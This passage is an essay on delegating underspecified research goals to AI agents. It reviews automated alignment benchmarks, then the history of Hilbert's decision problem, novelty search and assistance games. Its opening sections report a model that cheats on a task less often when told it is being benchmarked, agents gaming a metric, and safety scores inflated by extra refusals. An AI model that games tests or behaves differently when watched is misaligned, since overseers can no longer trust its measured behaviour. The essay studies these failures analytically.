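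| It gets a high score | It behaves well in use | Models that behave better when they recognise a test |

Chen and colleagues accepted a test only if the untrained model scored below 0.9 out of 1, so that there was room for improvement. This rule is sensible, but it excludes rare failures. A fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand would hardly lower the score, so a test for it would not qualify, even though that fault could be the most dangerous.

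The last row has become more pressing. peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version (57% and 53%). peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from one task, but a developer who relied on the 7% figure would badly underestimate how often the model cheats.

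Training can also damage abilities that the score doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly harmed general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following, but instruction-following still got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed because the test was too small to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Another easy way to make a model look safe is to have it refuse more requests. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this and set a limit on refusals of harmless requests. In a week-long search on a larger model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48.0 but exceeded the limit, and the best attempt within it got only 21.6. They set no similar limit on the loss of abilities such as translation or programming. Many of the agents' methods may have protected these abilities anyway, because 63% included a step that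 keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Such a step doesn't require a list of everything worth protecting, but it also limits how much a method can improve the model.

Someone also has to check that the measure remains informative. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by Arcadia Impact's alignment team, describes one run in which the agents reached the top of the scale immediately and another in which a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent was gaming the metric. Fallible humans chose the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, although its blog version says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works.

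### Choosing between research proposals

No existing test measures which safety project is most worth doing, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as what research could help anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing them in pairs.

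At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, and it was higher still when that researcher's scores for the two proposals were at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 such pairs, and they estimate that other experienced researchers would match its labels 77% of the time.

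The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, and the worst about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 barely beat chance. Stronger models will not necessarily do better. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent and good at pleasing AI graders, but poor at working out what a user wants.

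One cause of the errors, similar to what happened with the Erdős problems, was that the models favoured proposals that answered the written question well, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

The experts' labels are not a firm standard either. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 could not search the web. The researchers and Fable 5 might have chosen differently with more time and access to sources.

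*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses a different fit criterion for research judgement and gets a very different result. It measures how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score on a fixed problem. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Sherburn's definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, but the benchmark supplies the problem and tests only the experiments. Models may therefore be much better at pursuing a measurable goal than at choosing one, though the two benchmarks tested different models on different kinds of research.

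### Whether "aligned" has a stable meaning

Some people expect that solving enough measurable parts of alignment will solve the whole problem. On this view, researchers don't need a complete definition of safety, just as doctors could treat diseases without agreeing on a definition of health. When someone discovers a new failure, they can write a test for it and set agents to work on it. Chen and colleagues suggest automating the test writing, so that a few transcripts of a new failure would be enough to generate a test. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that automated experiments could test and improve the ways people evaluate harder alignment work, so progress on the measurable parts might make more of the problem measurable.

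Chen and colleagues' results give this view some support. When agents trained a model against a single test for prompt injection, they closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but made almost no progress on one other test and did worse on another. Gains from training against several tests carried over to hidden ones. In the week-long search on a larger model, 116 of 340 attempts improved all ten kinds of behaviour measured, so improvements in different behaviours did not seem to conflict much.

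The gains also seem to have a limit. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method gained 6.2 points in Petri's conversations, compared with 6.6 for the best method. For deception, the best method did no better than a mid-ranked one. One possible explanation is that a model can learn only a limited amount from a given set of tests.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that more tests will not produce a definition, because there is no fixed target for them to approximate. If we call a system misaligned whenever it causes harm, we can always find an intention afterwards that it violated. Großmann imagines an AI system in 2000 that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its users would have been delighted, and if transformers later caused a disaster, it would make little sense to say the system had been misaligned all along. So we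 have to fix the target in advance, but people's values differ, conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them.

This last point is Großmann's best, because better measurement does not remove the problem. Suppose a company measures sycophancy by asking users whether the model was honest with them. If years of using flattering models have led people to hear disagreement as rudeness, the score could improve while the model gets worse by today's standards. Someone would then have to decide whether today's standards or the new ones should count.

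Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals can be achieved under restricted conditions, so Chen and colleagues' results don't contradict him. Unlike the optimists, he argues that such results don't combine into broader alignment, partly because systems that behave well individually can behave badly as a group. He also considers Gabriel and Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles chosen through a fair process, instead of with one set of values. He finds this more plausible but replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

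His argument shows that no list of tests can be final or neutral, but it does not show that alignment has no stable content. People may disagree about borderline cases and still agree about many others. For example, a model that invents laboratory results or leaks patients' records would be unacceptable under almost any values that people actually hold.

The experiments provide little evidence about those edges. Chen and colleagues chose hidden tests that involved the same mechanism as the visible ones, so their results suggest that "lying under pressure" corresponds to something real in a model, but not that "deception" or "safety" does. In TASTE, reading problems, unclear proposals and ignorance of earlier work accounted for 37% of the researchers' disagreements, and different expectations about how AI will behave for another 23%. Only 21% came from giving different weight to qualities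 such as importance and novelty, which is the closest thing in the study to a conflict of values. But the ten researchers came from two organisations in one field and were judging research proposals, so the results can't show how far the public would agree about what AI should do.

TASTE lends more support to a different worry. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even if alignment were perfectly well defined, automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A LessWrong commenter on the paper compares this risk to aircraft that flew into terrain while their autopilots did exactly what their specifications required. If experienced researchers agree on a proposal's merits about as often as they would by chance, their approval is a weak safeguard against such errors.

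Researchers could test Großmann's claim more directly by asking people in several countries and occupations which of a few hundred model behaviours they would accept. They could build tests from half of the answers, train a model on those tests and see whether people accept its behaviour in the other half. They could also repeat the survey every few years to see how much the answers had changed. It would be hard to tell how much of any change the models had caused, because people's views also change for other reasons.

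## Hilbert's decision problem, a goal nobody could state in full

In the 1920s, the logicians around David Hilbert in Göttingen mostly agreed that they wanted a routine method for settling any question in logic, but they could not say exactly what counted as a method. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied the missing definition in 1936 and used it to prove that no such method exists. People who disagree about what "aligned" means, by contrast, may value different things.

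### What Hilbert's group asked for

Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann apparently named the problem in a lecture in May 1921. *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 lecture on the decision problem* (Mancosu and Zach, 2015) includes the text and a partial translation. Behmann compared proving theorems in symbolic logic to playing chess, where the rules determine which moves are allowed but not which ones a player should make. He wanted rules for choosing the moves too, so that anyone could find out whether a statement was true in finitely many steps by following instructions, without thinking. Mathematicians could then delegate proofs to assistants, as they already delegated numerical calculations. Behmann added that perhaps a machine could do this work one day.

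Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann gave the best-known version of the decision problem (*Entscheidungsproblem* in German) in a 1928 textbook, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*. It concerns first-order logic, whose formulas combine "and", "or" and "not" with "for every x" and "there is an x". A formula is valid if it is true whatever objects it is about and whatever its predicates mean. For example, "everything is F or not F" is valid, but "something is F" is not. Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula is valid. They expected that the same kind of procedure for a richer logic would determine whether any mathematical proposition was provable. It could also determine whether the axioms of mathematics contradicted each other, an urgent question after logicians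 had found paradoxes in set theory.

Logicians already had procedures for some kinds of formula. If every predicate describes one object at a time, like "is red" but not "is larger than", checking small worlds is enough. With k predicates, an object can have at most 2^k combinations of properties, and the formula cannot distinguish between two objects with the same combination. A formula that fails in some world therefore fails in one with at most 2^k objects. "If something is red, everything is red" has one predicate, so only worlds with one or two objects need checking. It fails in a world with one red object and one that is not red. Hilbert outlined this method in a lecture course in the winter of 1922–23.

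The method stops working when formulas contain relations. Suppose a formula requires that every object has another larger than it, that nothing is larger than itself, and that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. No finite world satisfies it, because a sequence of larger and larger objects would eventually repeat one, and that object would have to be larger than itself. The whole numbers do satisfy the formula, but someone who checked only finite worlds would never find an example.

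### A gap that mattered only if the answer was no

If somebody had found a decision procedure, they could have published it without a general definition of "procedure". Other logicians would have followed the instructions, seen that no step needed insight, and checked the proof that the answers were always right. Hilbert and Ackermann expected a procedure to exist, so they had little reason to notice that the definition was missing.

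Proving that no procedure exists, however, requires ruling out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. John von Neumann suspected in 1927 that none existed, but admitted he had "no clue whatsoever" how anyone would prove it.

In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church (1936) proposed a definition of what it means to calculate a function. He began by showing why one was needed, using Fermat's equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Suppose someone asks for a function of n that equals 2 exactly when the equation has a solution in positive whole numbers. Such a function trivially exists. The interesting question is whether anybody can calculate its values, so the problem depends on what "calculate" means.

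Church proposed that the functions people can calculate are exactly the recursive functions. Roughly, a function is recursive if a finite set of equations determines each of its values by substitution alone. For example, the equations d(1) = 2 and d(n + 1) = d(n) + 2 define doubling, and substitution gives d(3) = 6. A second definition, which used a notation called the lambda calculus, turned out to cover the same functions. Church saw this agreement as evidence for his proposal, though he wrote that he could justify it only "so far as positive justification can ever be obtained" for matching a formal definition to an intuitive idea.

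The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) quotes a letter in which Church reported that Kurt Gödel found the lambda version of the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Emil Post objected that Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition, which would discourage people from testing it further. In requirements engineering terms, Post was asking for validation of Church's specification.

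### Turing's study of a person calculating

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from how a person calculates, by writing symbols on squared paper. A single long strip of squares would also work. The number of symbols must be finite, because otherwise some would look too alike to tell apart. The person can also take in only a few symbols at once, and Turing pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

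For similar reasons, Turing assumed that the person has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Their next step depends on their state of mind and the symbols in view. They may change a symbol, look at a nearby square or enter another state of mind. A machine with a paper tape and a finite table of instructions can do all of this.

Turing also gave a version that doesn't rely on states of mind. In it, the person stops after every step, goes away and forgets everything. They can still finish the calculation if they leave a note each time that explains how to carry out the next step and write the next note. The notes and the symbols on the paper then contain everything that matters about the calculation.

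Turing acknowledged that any such argument was an appeal to intuition and "rather unsatisfactory mathematically", but Gödel accepted Turing's analysis and later called it correct beyond any doubt. Turing also proved that his machines compute the same functions as Church's definitions, so a definition Gödel had earlier rejected had picked out the right functions.

Defining "procedure" let Turing reason about all procedures at once. His machines print 0s and 1s. Some print digits forever, while others print only finitely many. Each has a number that encodes its table of instructions. Suppose a machine D could always determine from this number whether a machine prints digits forever. Then one could build a machine H that goes through the numbers in order, uses D to skip the machines that don't, and prints the first digit of the first remaining machine, the second digit of the second, and so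 on.

If D exists, H never gets stuck, because D always answers and every digit H needs exists. So D must approve H's own number. Suppose H is the 50th machine that D approves. When H reaches its own number, it has to print its own 50th digit. To find that digit, it must repeat everything it has done so far, which brings it back to the same point without the digit. H therefore gets stuck, which is a contradiction, so D cannot exist.

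Turing used this result to prove that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. He then showed how to write, for any machine, a first-order formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A decision procedure for first-order logic would therefore decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which no machine can do. Church had reached the same conclusion independently and published it a few months earlier in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936).

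Half of what Hilbert wanted is still possible, because a machine can confirm that a valid formula is valid. Turing described a machine that finds every provable formula, and Gödel had shown that every valid first-order formula is provable, so the machine will eventually find any valid formula. If a formula is not valid, someone waiting for it to appear may wait forever without learning that it never will.

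### What elicitation could have drawn from Hilbert

An interviewer in 1928 could have learned a lot about what Hilbert's group wanted. They had already answered several of the obvious questions in print:

| Question | Answer on record |
|---|---|
| Must the method work for every formula? | Yes, though methods for some formulas count as progress |
| May it occasionally need a clever idea? | No, according to Behmann |
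| May it take longer than a human lifetime? | Probably, since Hilbert and Ackermann wanted to decide questions "at least in principle" |
| Would a proof that no method exists settle the problem? | Yes, according to Hilbert's lecture of 1900 |
| What exactly is a method? | Only examples and informal descriptions |

The fourth answer is the most valuable, because an agent told only to find a procedure might treat an impossibility proof as a failure. Hilbert (1902), in *Mathematical Problems*, argued that every definite problem must have either an answer or a proof that no answer is possible. He cited squaring the circle, which mathematicians had settled satisfactorily "in another sense than that originally intended". He also cited the perpetual motion machine. Physicists learned more by asking what would make one impossible, which led them to the conservation of energy.

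Hilbert would therefore very likely have said yes if an interviewer had asked, but he probably wouldn't have expected the question to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it doubtful that he ever thought, before 1936, that his own problem might be impossible. He and Ackermann removed an optimistic sentence about it from the 1938 edition of their book.

The last question in the table is harder. A good interviewer who kept asking Hilbert how he could tell whether something was a method might have obtained the conditions that logicians still use informally. The instructions must be finite and exact, they must produce a result in finitely many steps, a person must be able to follow them with pencil and paper, and no step may require ingenuity. The list is useful, but it leaves "ingenuity" undefined, so nobody could have used it to prove anything about all possible methods.

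Turing got further with an approach closer to observation. He described what people do when they calculate, including things too obvious for anyone to mention in an interview, such as how many digits they can take in at once. He also knew he needed the description to reason about every possible machine, so it had to be simple.

Prototypes would have had mixed results. Each decision method for a limited class of formulas was in effect a working prototype. Hilbert and Ackermann took these successes as progress towards a full solution, but nothing in them indicated that a full solution was impossible. The proposed definitions of "procedure" were prototypes too. Gödel's reactions to them fit the idea that people know what they want when they see it, but he recognised the right definition only when Turing presented it in terms of a person calculating. An expert may therefore reject a prototype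 because of how it is presented, even when its content is right.

A graph of softgoals would have shown a conflict between saving labour and keeping mathematics worth doing, because mathematicians disagreed about whether success was desirable. Behmann thought a general procedure would turn mathematics into "one enormous triviality" and found the prospect wonderful. Hermann Weyl, another of Hilbert's students, and the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy disliked the idea. Hardy said in 1928 that he expected no such procedure and called this "very fortunate", because otherwise mathematicians would have nothing left to do. But the graph could not have shown that the goal was unattainable and that the conflict would therefore never arise.

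### How to look for something unknown

Plato's *Meno* contains an argument that such a search should be impossible. Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. If people know what they are looking for, they have no need to search, and if they don't, they cannot begin. Socrates replies that the soul already has the knowledge and recollects it. To illustrate this, he questions an uneducated slave until the slave works out how to double the area of a square.

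Michael Polanyi offered a less mystical answer in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He argued that researchers have a tacit foreknowledge of what they have not yet discovered. They sense that something is hidden and feel themselves getting closer to it before they can describe it. This fits how logicians recognised mechanical methods long before anyone defined them.

Polanyi accepted, though, that foreknowledge could prove a delusion. Hilbert was sure that a decision procedure existed, while von Neumann suspected that none did. Both were outstanding mathematicians, and in 1928 nobody could have proved which of them was right. Polanyi's account explains how researchers can start searching, but it does little to help someone who delegates the search decide whose hunch to follow.

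The philosopher Thomas Nickles gave an answer that is easier to turn into instructions. In "What Is a Problem That We May Solve It?" (1981), he treats a problem as a set of constraints on the solution plus a demand to find it. A researcher can know many of the constraints without knowing the solution, and so can recognise a solution that meets them. When constraints are vague or missing, people know the problem itself only in part.

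Applied to the decision problem in 1928, this shows that most of the goal was already clear:

| Constraint on the procedure | How well logicians understood it in 1928 |
|---|---|
| It covers every first-order formula | Well, because they could say exactly what a formula was |
| It always finishes | Well |
| It gives the correct answer | Fairly well, although they had no precise definition of an interpretation |
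| It needs no ingenuity | Well enough to judge a particular procedure, but not to survey all possible ones |

The vague constraint was the one that prevented a proof of impossibility. Nickles's approach therefore suggests asking whether people could still use each constraint if the search failed, because people who can recognise only success won't know when to give up.

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

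In "The Structure of Ill Structured Problems" (1973), Herbert Simon described how people work on problems that lack a clear test for success or a fixed set of possible moves. His example was an architect who begins designing a house without a complete list of requirements. Planning one part brings up further requirements from memory, the client or the site, and each part becomes a fairly well-structured problem when the architect turns to it. Simon thought that most problems start out ill-structured and that the solver's work gives them structure.

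Logicians working on the decision problem first solved special cases, then struggled with the general one, and clarified what "procedure" meant only when they needed to for a proof. Their experience explains why it is often unreasonable to expect a research goal to be completely specified at the start.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described a more difficult kind of problem in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973). They called problems such as urban poverty "wicked", as opposed to "tame" ones such as solving an equation or analysing an unknown chemical compound. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, some of which also apply to research goals:

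| Property of a wicked problem | Does it apply to research goals? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can state it definitively | Often at first, as with the decision problem until 1936 |
| Nothing shows when to stop | Often, though a proof ends the search |
| Answers are better or worse, not true or false | For qualities such as clarity, but not for theorems |
| No final test of an answer exists | For a new reactor, whose effects continue for decades, but not for a proof |
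| Every attempt has lasting consequences | Rarely in mathematics, but often in trials on patients |
| Nobody can list the possible answers or permitted steps | Usually, although Turing found a way to number all procedures |
| Every case is essentially unique | Partly, since methods often carry over |
| The problem is a symptom of another | Often; doubts about consistency made the decision problem more urgent |
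| The chosen explanation determines the remedy | Often, when researchers are looking for a cause |
| The planner has no right to be wrong | Mostly not, since nobody blames scientists for testing a hypothesis that fails |

The last property marks the main difference. Rittel and Webber contrasted planners, who are responsible for how their decisions affect people, with scientists, who may propose ideas that others refute. Many research goals are therefore ill-structured without being wicked. They become wicked when the research itself can harm people or when its results will change how people live.

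A goal may be unclear because people's values conflict or because they lack knowledge. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, makes this distinction and treats only problems with both difficulties as fully wicked. The decision problem was unclear mainly because mathematicians lacked knowledge, so further negotiation between Hilbert and Hardy would not have produced a definition of "procedure". Choosing between a faster reactor and a safer one is partly a conflict of values, which more computing time won't settle.

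Unclear problems can still have useful partial answers. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) considered whether their ten problems were wicked, and concluded that there was hope of partly solving sharper versions of them. Similarly, computer scientists now use many procedures for particular parts of logic and mathematics, although no single procedure covers everything. But people may sharpen a problem until it no longer includes what they cared about. A method for formulas about single properties was an achievement, but it could not handle relations as basic as "larger than".

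### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

If people cannot describe a goal well, an agent might do better to ignore it for a while. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this on simulated robots navigating a maze. They first published the experiments in 2008 and gave a fuller account in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011).

A small neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary search repeatedly copied and altered the networks that scored best. In one version of the search, a robot scored more highly the closer it finished to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, it scored more highly the further it finished from places where other robots had ended up. The novelty score was the average distance to the nearest of these finishing points:

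novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, x₁) + … + dist(x, x_k)]

Here x is where the robot finished, and x₁ to x_k are the k nearest finishing points of other robots, including some from earlier generations.

The harder maze had a dead end close to the goal. A robot that entered it scored well for closeness, even though it would have to move away from the goal to reach the correct route. The search that rewarded closeness therefore kept producing robots that went into the dead end. In novelty search, robots no longer scored well for finishing there once enough others had done so, which gave robots that went elsewhere the advantage.

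Both methods solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,300 evaluations on average and the search for the goal about 56,300. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the search for the goal in only 3. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative a measure of closeness to it is.

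The history of the decision problem partly fits this. Solving one class of formulas after another could not lead to a general procedure, although it looked like progress towards one. Church had developed the lambda calculus as part of a new foundation for logic. That foundation turned out to be inconsistent, but the lambda calculus survived and gave one of the first definitions of computability. A manager who funded only work that brought a decision procedure visibly closer might well have stopped Church's work.

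Turing came up with his machines by working directly on Hilbert's problem. Hilbert had warned in 1900 that anyone who looks for methods without a definite problem in mind "seeks for the most part in vain". A clear problem can lead people to new ideas even if its author expects the wrong answer.

The maze experiments also made novelty search look better than it would on most research goals, where there are endless ways to do something new and useless. Lehman and Stanley counted two robots as behaving differently if they finished in different places. An enclosed maze has a limited number of places to finish, so a search that keeps trying new ones is likely to reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could count as novel by wandering away, and novelty search succeeded in only a few runs out of a hundred.

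Later work confirmed that the choice of what counts as different matters greatly. Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues argued in "Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective" (2019) that novelty search eventually approaches a uniform random search over the kinds of behaviour the experimenter chooses to distinguish. This is useful if those kinds are few and include the one people want. In "When Novelty Is Not Enough" (2011), Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez found that searching for novelty alone did poorly on another deceptive task, and that combining it with the objective worked better.

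The safest lesson for a research agent is probably to reserve part of the budget for unfamiliar approaches and have a person review the results. Somebody still needs the goal to recognise a useful result. Even in the maze, the search stopped only when a robot reached the goal.

### Agents that remain unsure what a person wants

Another approach is to have the agent pursue the person's goal while staying uncertain about what that goal is. Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed this in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on an objective θ that only the person knows at the start. The agent begins with probabilities for what θ might be and updates them as it watches what the person does. Inverse reward design applies similar reasoning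 to an objective that someone has already written down.

Because the agent is rewarded only if the person gets what they want, it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Suppose a research agent is considering switching to another line of research. It estimates a 60% chance that the switch would gain the person 10 points and a 40% chance that it would lose them 20.

| What the agent does | Expected value |
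|---|---|
| Makes the change without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Carries on as before | 0 |
| Proposes the change to a person who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

If the person will approve the change only when it is good, the agent does best by asking. If the person instead judges correctly with probability q, the value of asking is 6q − 8(1 − q), or 14q − 8, which is positive only when the person is right more than about 57% of the time. At q = 0.8 the value is 3.2, so the agent should still ask. If the person is only guessing, q is 0.5 and the value is −1, so the agent would do better to carry on as before.

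In this example, the change is either good or bad for the person, even if they can't tell which. "The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" (2019), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, extends assistance games to people who are still learning what they like. In it, a person discovers the value of several options by trying them while a robot helps. Chan and colleagues found that the people who do best alone are not always the easiest to help, because the robot learns more from those whose choices reveal what they have experienced. A chemist who finds out what matters by evaluating candidate catalysts is in a similar position.

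The approach is less useful if the person has no settled objective, because the agent's probabilities then have no correct answer to converge on. The person may form a preference while answering the agent's question, and a differently worded question might have produced a different one. The agent could even steer the person towards preferences that are easy to satisfy and score well by its own measure.

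Whether Hilbert's group had a settled objective depends on what Turing did, which is disputed. Gödel thought that logicians already had the concept of a mechanical procedure but had not perceived it "sharply" until Turing showed them how. If Gödel was right, Hilbert's group wanted something definite all along, and a patient assistant could in principle have learned what it was from the methods they accepted and rejected. Post was more cautious. He called Church's proposal a working hypothesis, which leaves people free to revise the definition if they find a counterexample.

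Gödel's view is plausible for computability, since very different definitions turned out to be equivalent. It is much less plausible for a goal such as "make this field healthier" or "find something interesting in these data". Two reasonable people could develop such a goal in opposite directions, and the person who set it could choose either direction depending on what the agent showed them first.

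### What people can still specify

Even when nobody can state the goal in full, people can say a lot about how to pursue it. Suppose Hilbert had delegated the decision problem in 1928 to a tireless assistant who did exactly what the instructions required. He could have written something like this without knowing what a procedure was:

- **Limits on means.** Spend no more than a stated amount of time and money. Don't replace "every formula" with an easier class without saying so. Don't rely on an unproved assumption unless the report states it.
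- **Duties to report.** Report every class of formulas that you can decide and every method that works only for valid ones. Explain any obstacle that would defeat a whole family of methods. If you have to define a term that the instructions leave vague, give the definition and some cases where people might dispute it.
- **Points for reconsidering the goal.** Stop for a discussion once a year, whenever someone proves a new limit on what axioms can do, and whenever the evidence begins to favour a negative answer. At each discussion, decide whether to keep looking for a procedure or to try to prove that none exists.

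These instructions would have prevented some predictable failures. An assistant told only to return a decision procedure might have worked forever, or returned one that covered only the easy formulas without saying so. The requirement to report definitions would have let Gödel and Post see Church's proposal in time to object.

The points for reconsidering the goal would have been useful in 1931, when Gödel published his incompleteness theorems. They showed that no consistent, finitely specified system of axioms for arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers. Jacques Herbrand, who had worked on the decision problem, wrote that year that a solution seemed unlikely, though nobody had proved it impossible. At a discussion that year, Hilbert's group could reasonably have divided its work between continuing to look for a procedure and trying to show that none existed.

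A review can still miss an important result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gödel's first theorem was already enough to show that first-order logic is undecidable, but more than three decades passed before Martin Davis pointed this out. An instruction to stop when a relevant result appears works only if somebody sees that the result is relevant. Annual reviews take place whether or not anyone does, so a sensible set of instructions would include both, even though in some years there would be nothing to discuss.

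People also need to decide how much of its intermediate work an agent should report. To prove his result, Turing designed a universal machine, which can do the work of any other machine if its tape contains a description of that machine. The universal machine was not part of the answer Hilbert had asked for, but it turned out to be a simple logical model of almost every modern digital computer. An assistant who returned only a correct proof that no decision procedure exists could have left the universal machine in a footnote, or used a different proof and never invented it.

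To address this, the agent could report only the constructions that do more than the proof needs, with one sentence on what else each might do. Reporting every intermediate construction would not work, because a long search produces thousands and most are useless. A universal machine would probably qualify for the shorter list, since it can imitate every other machine. Somebody would still have to read the list and see why the machine mattered, which very few people could have done in 1936.
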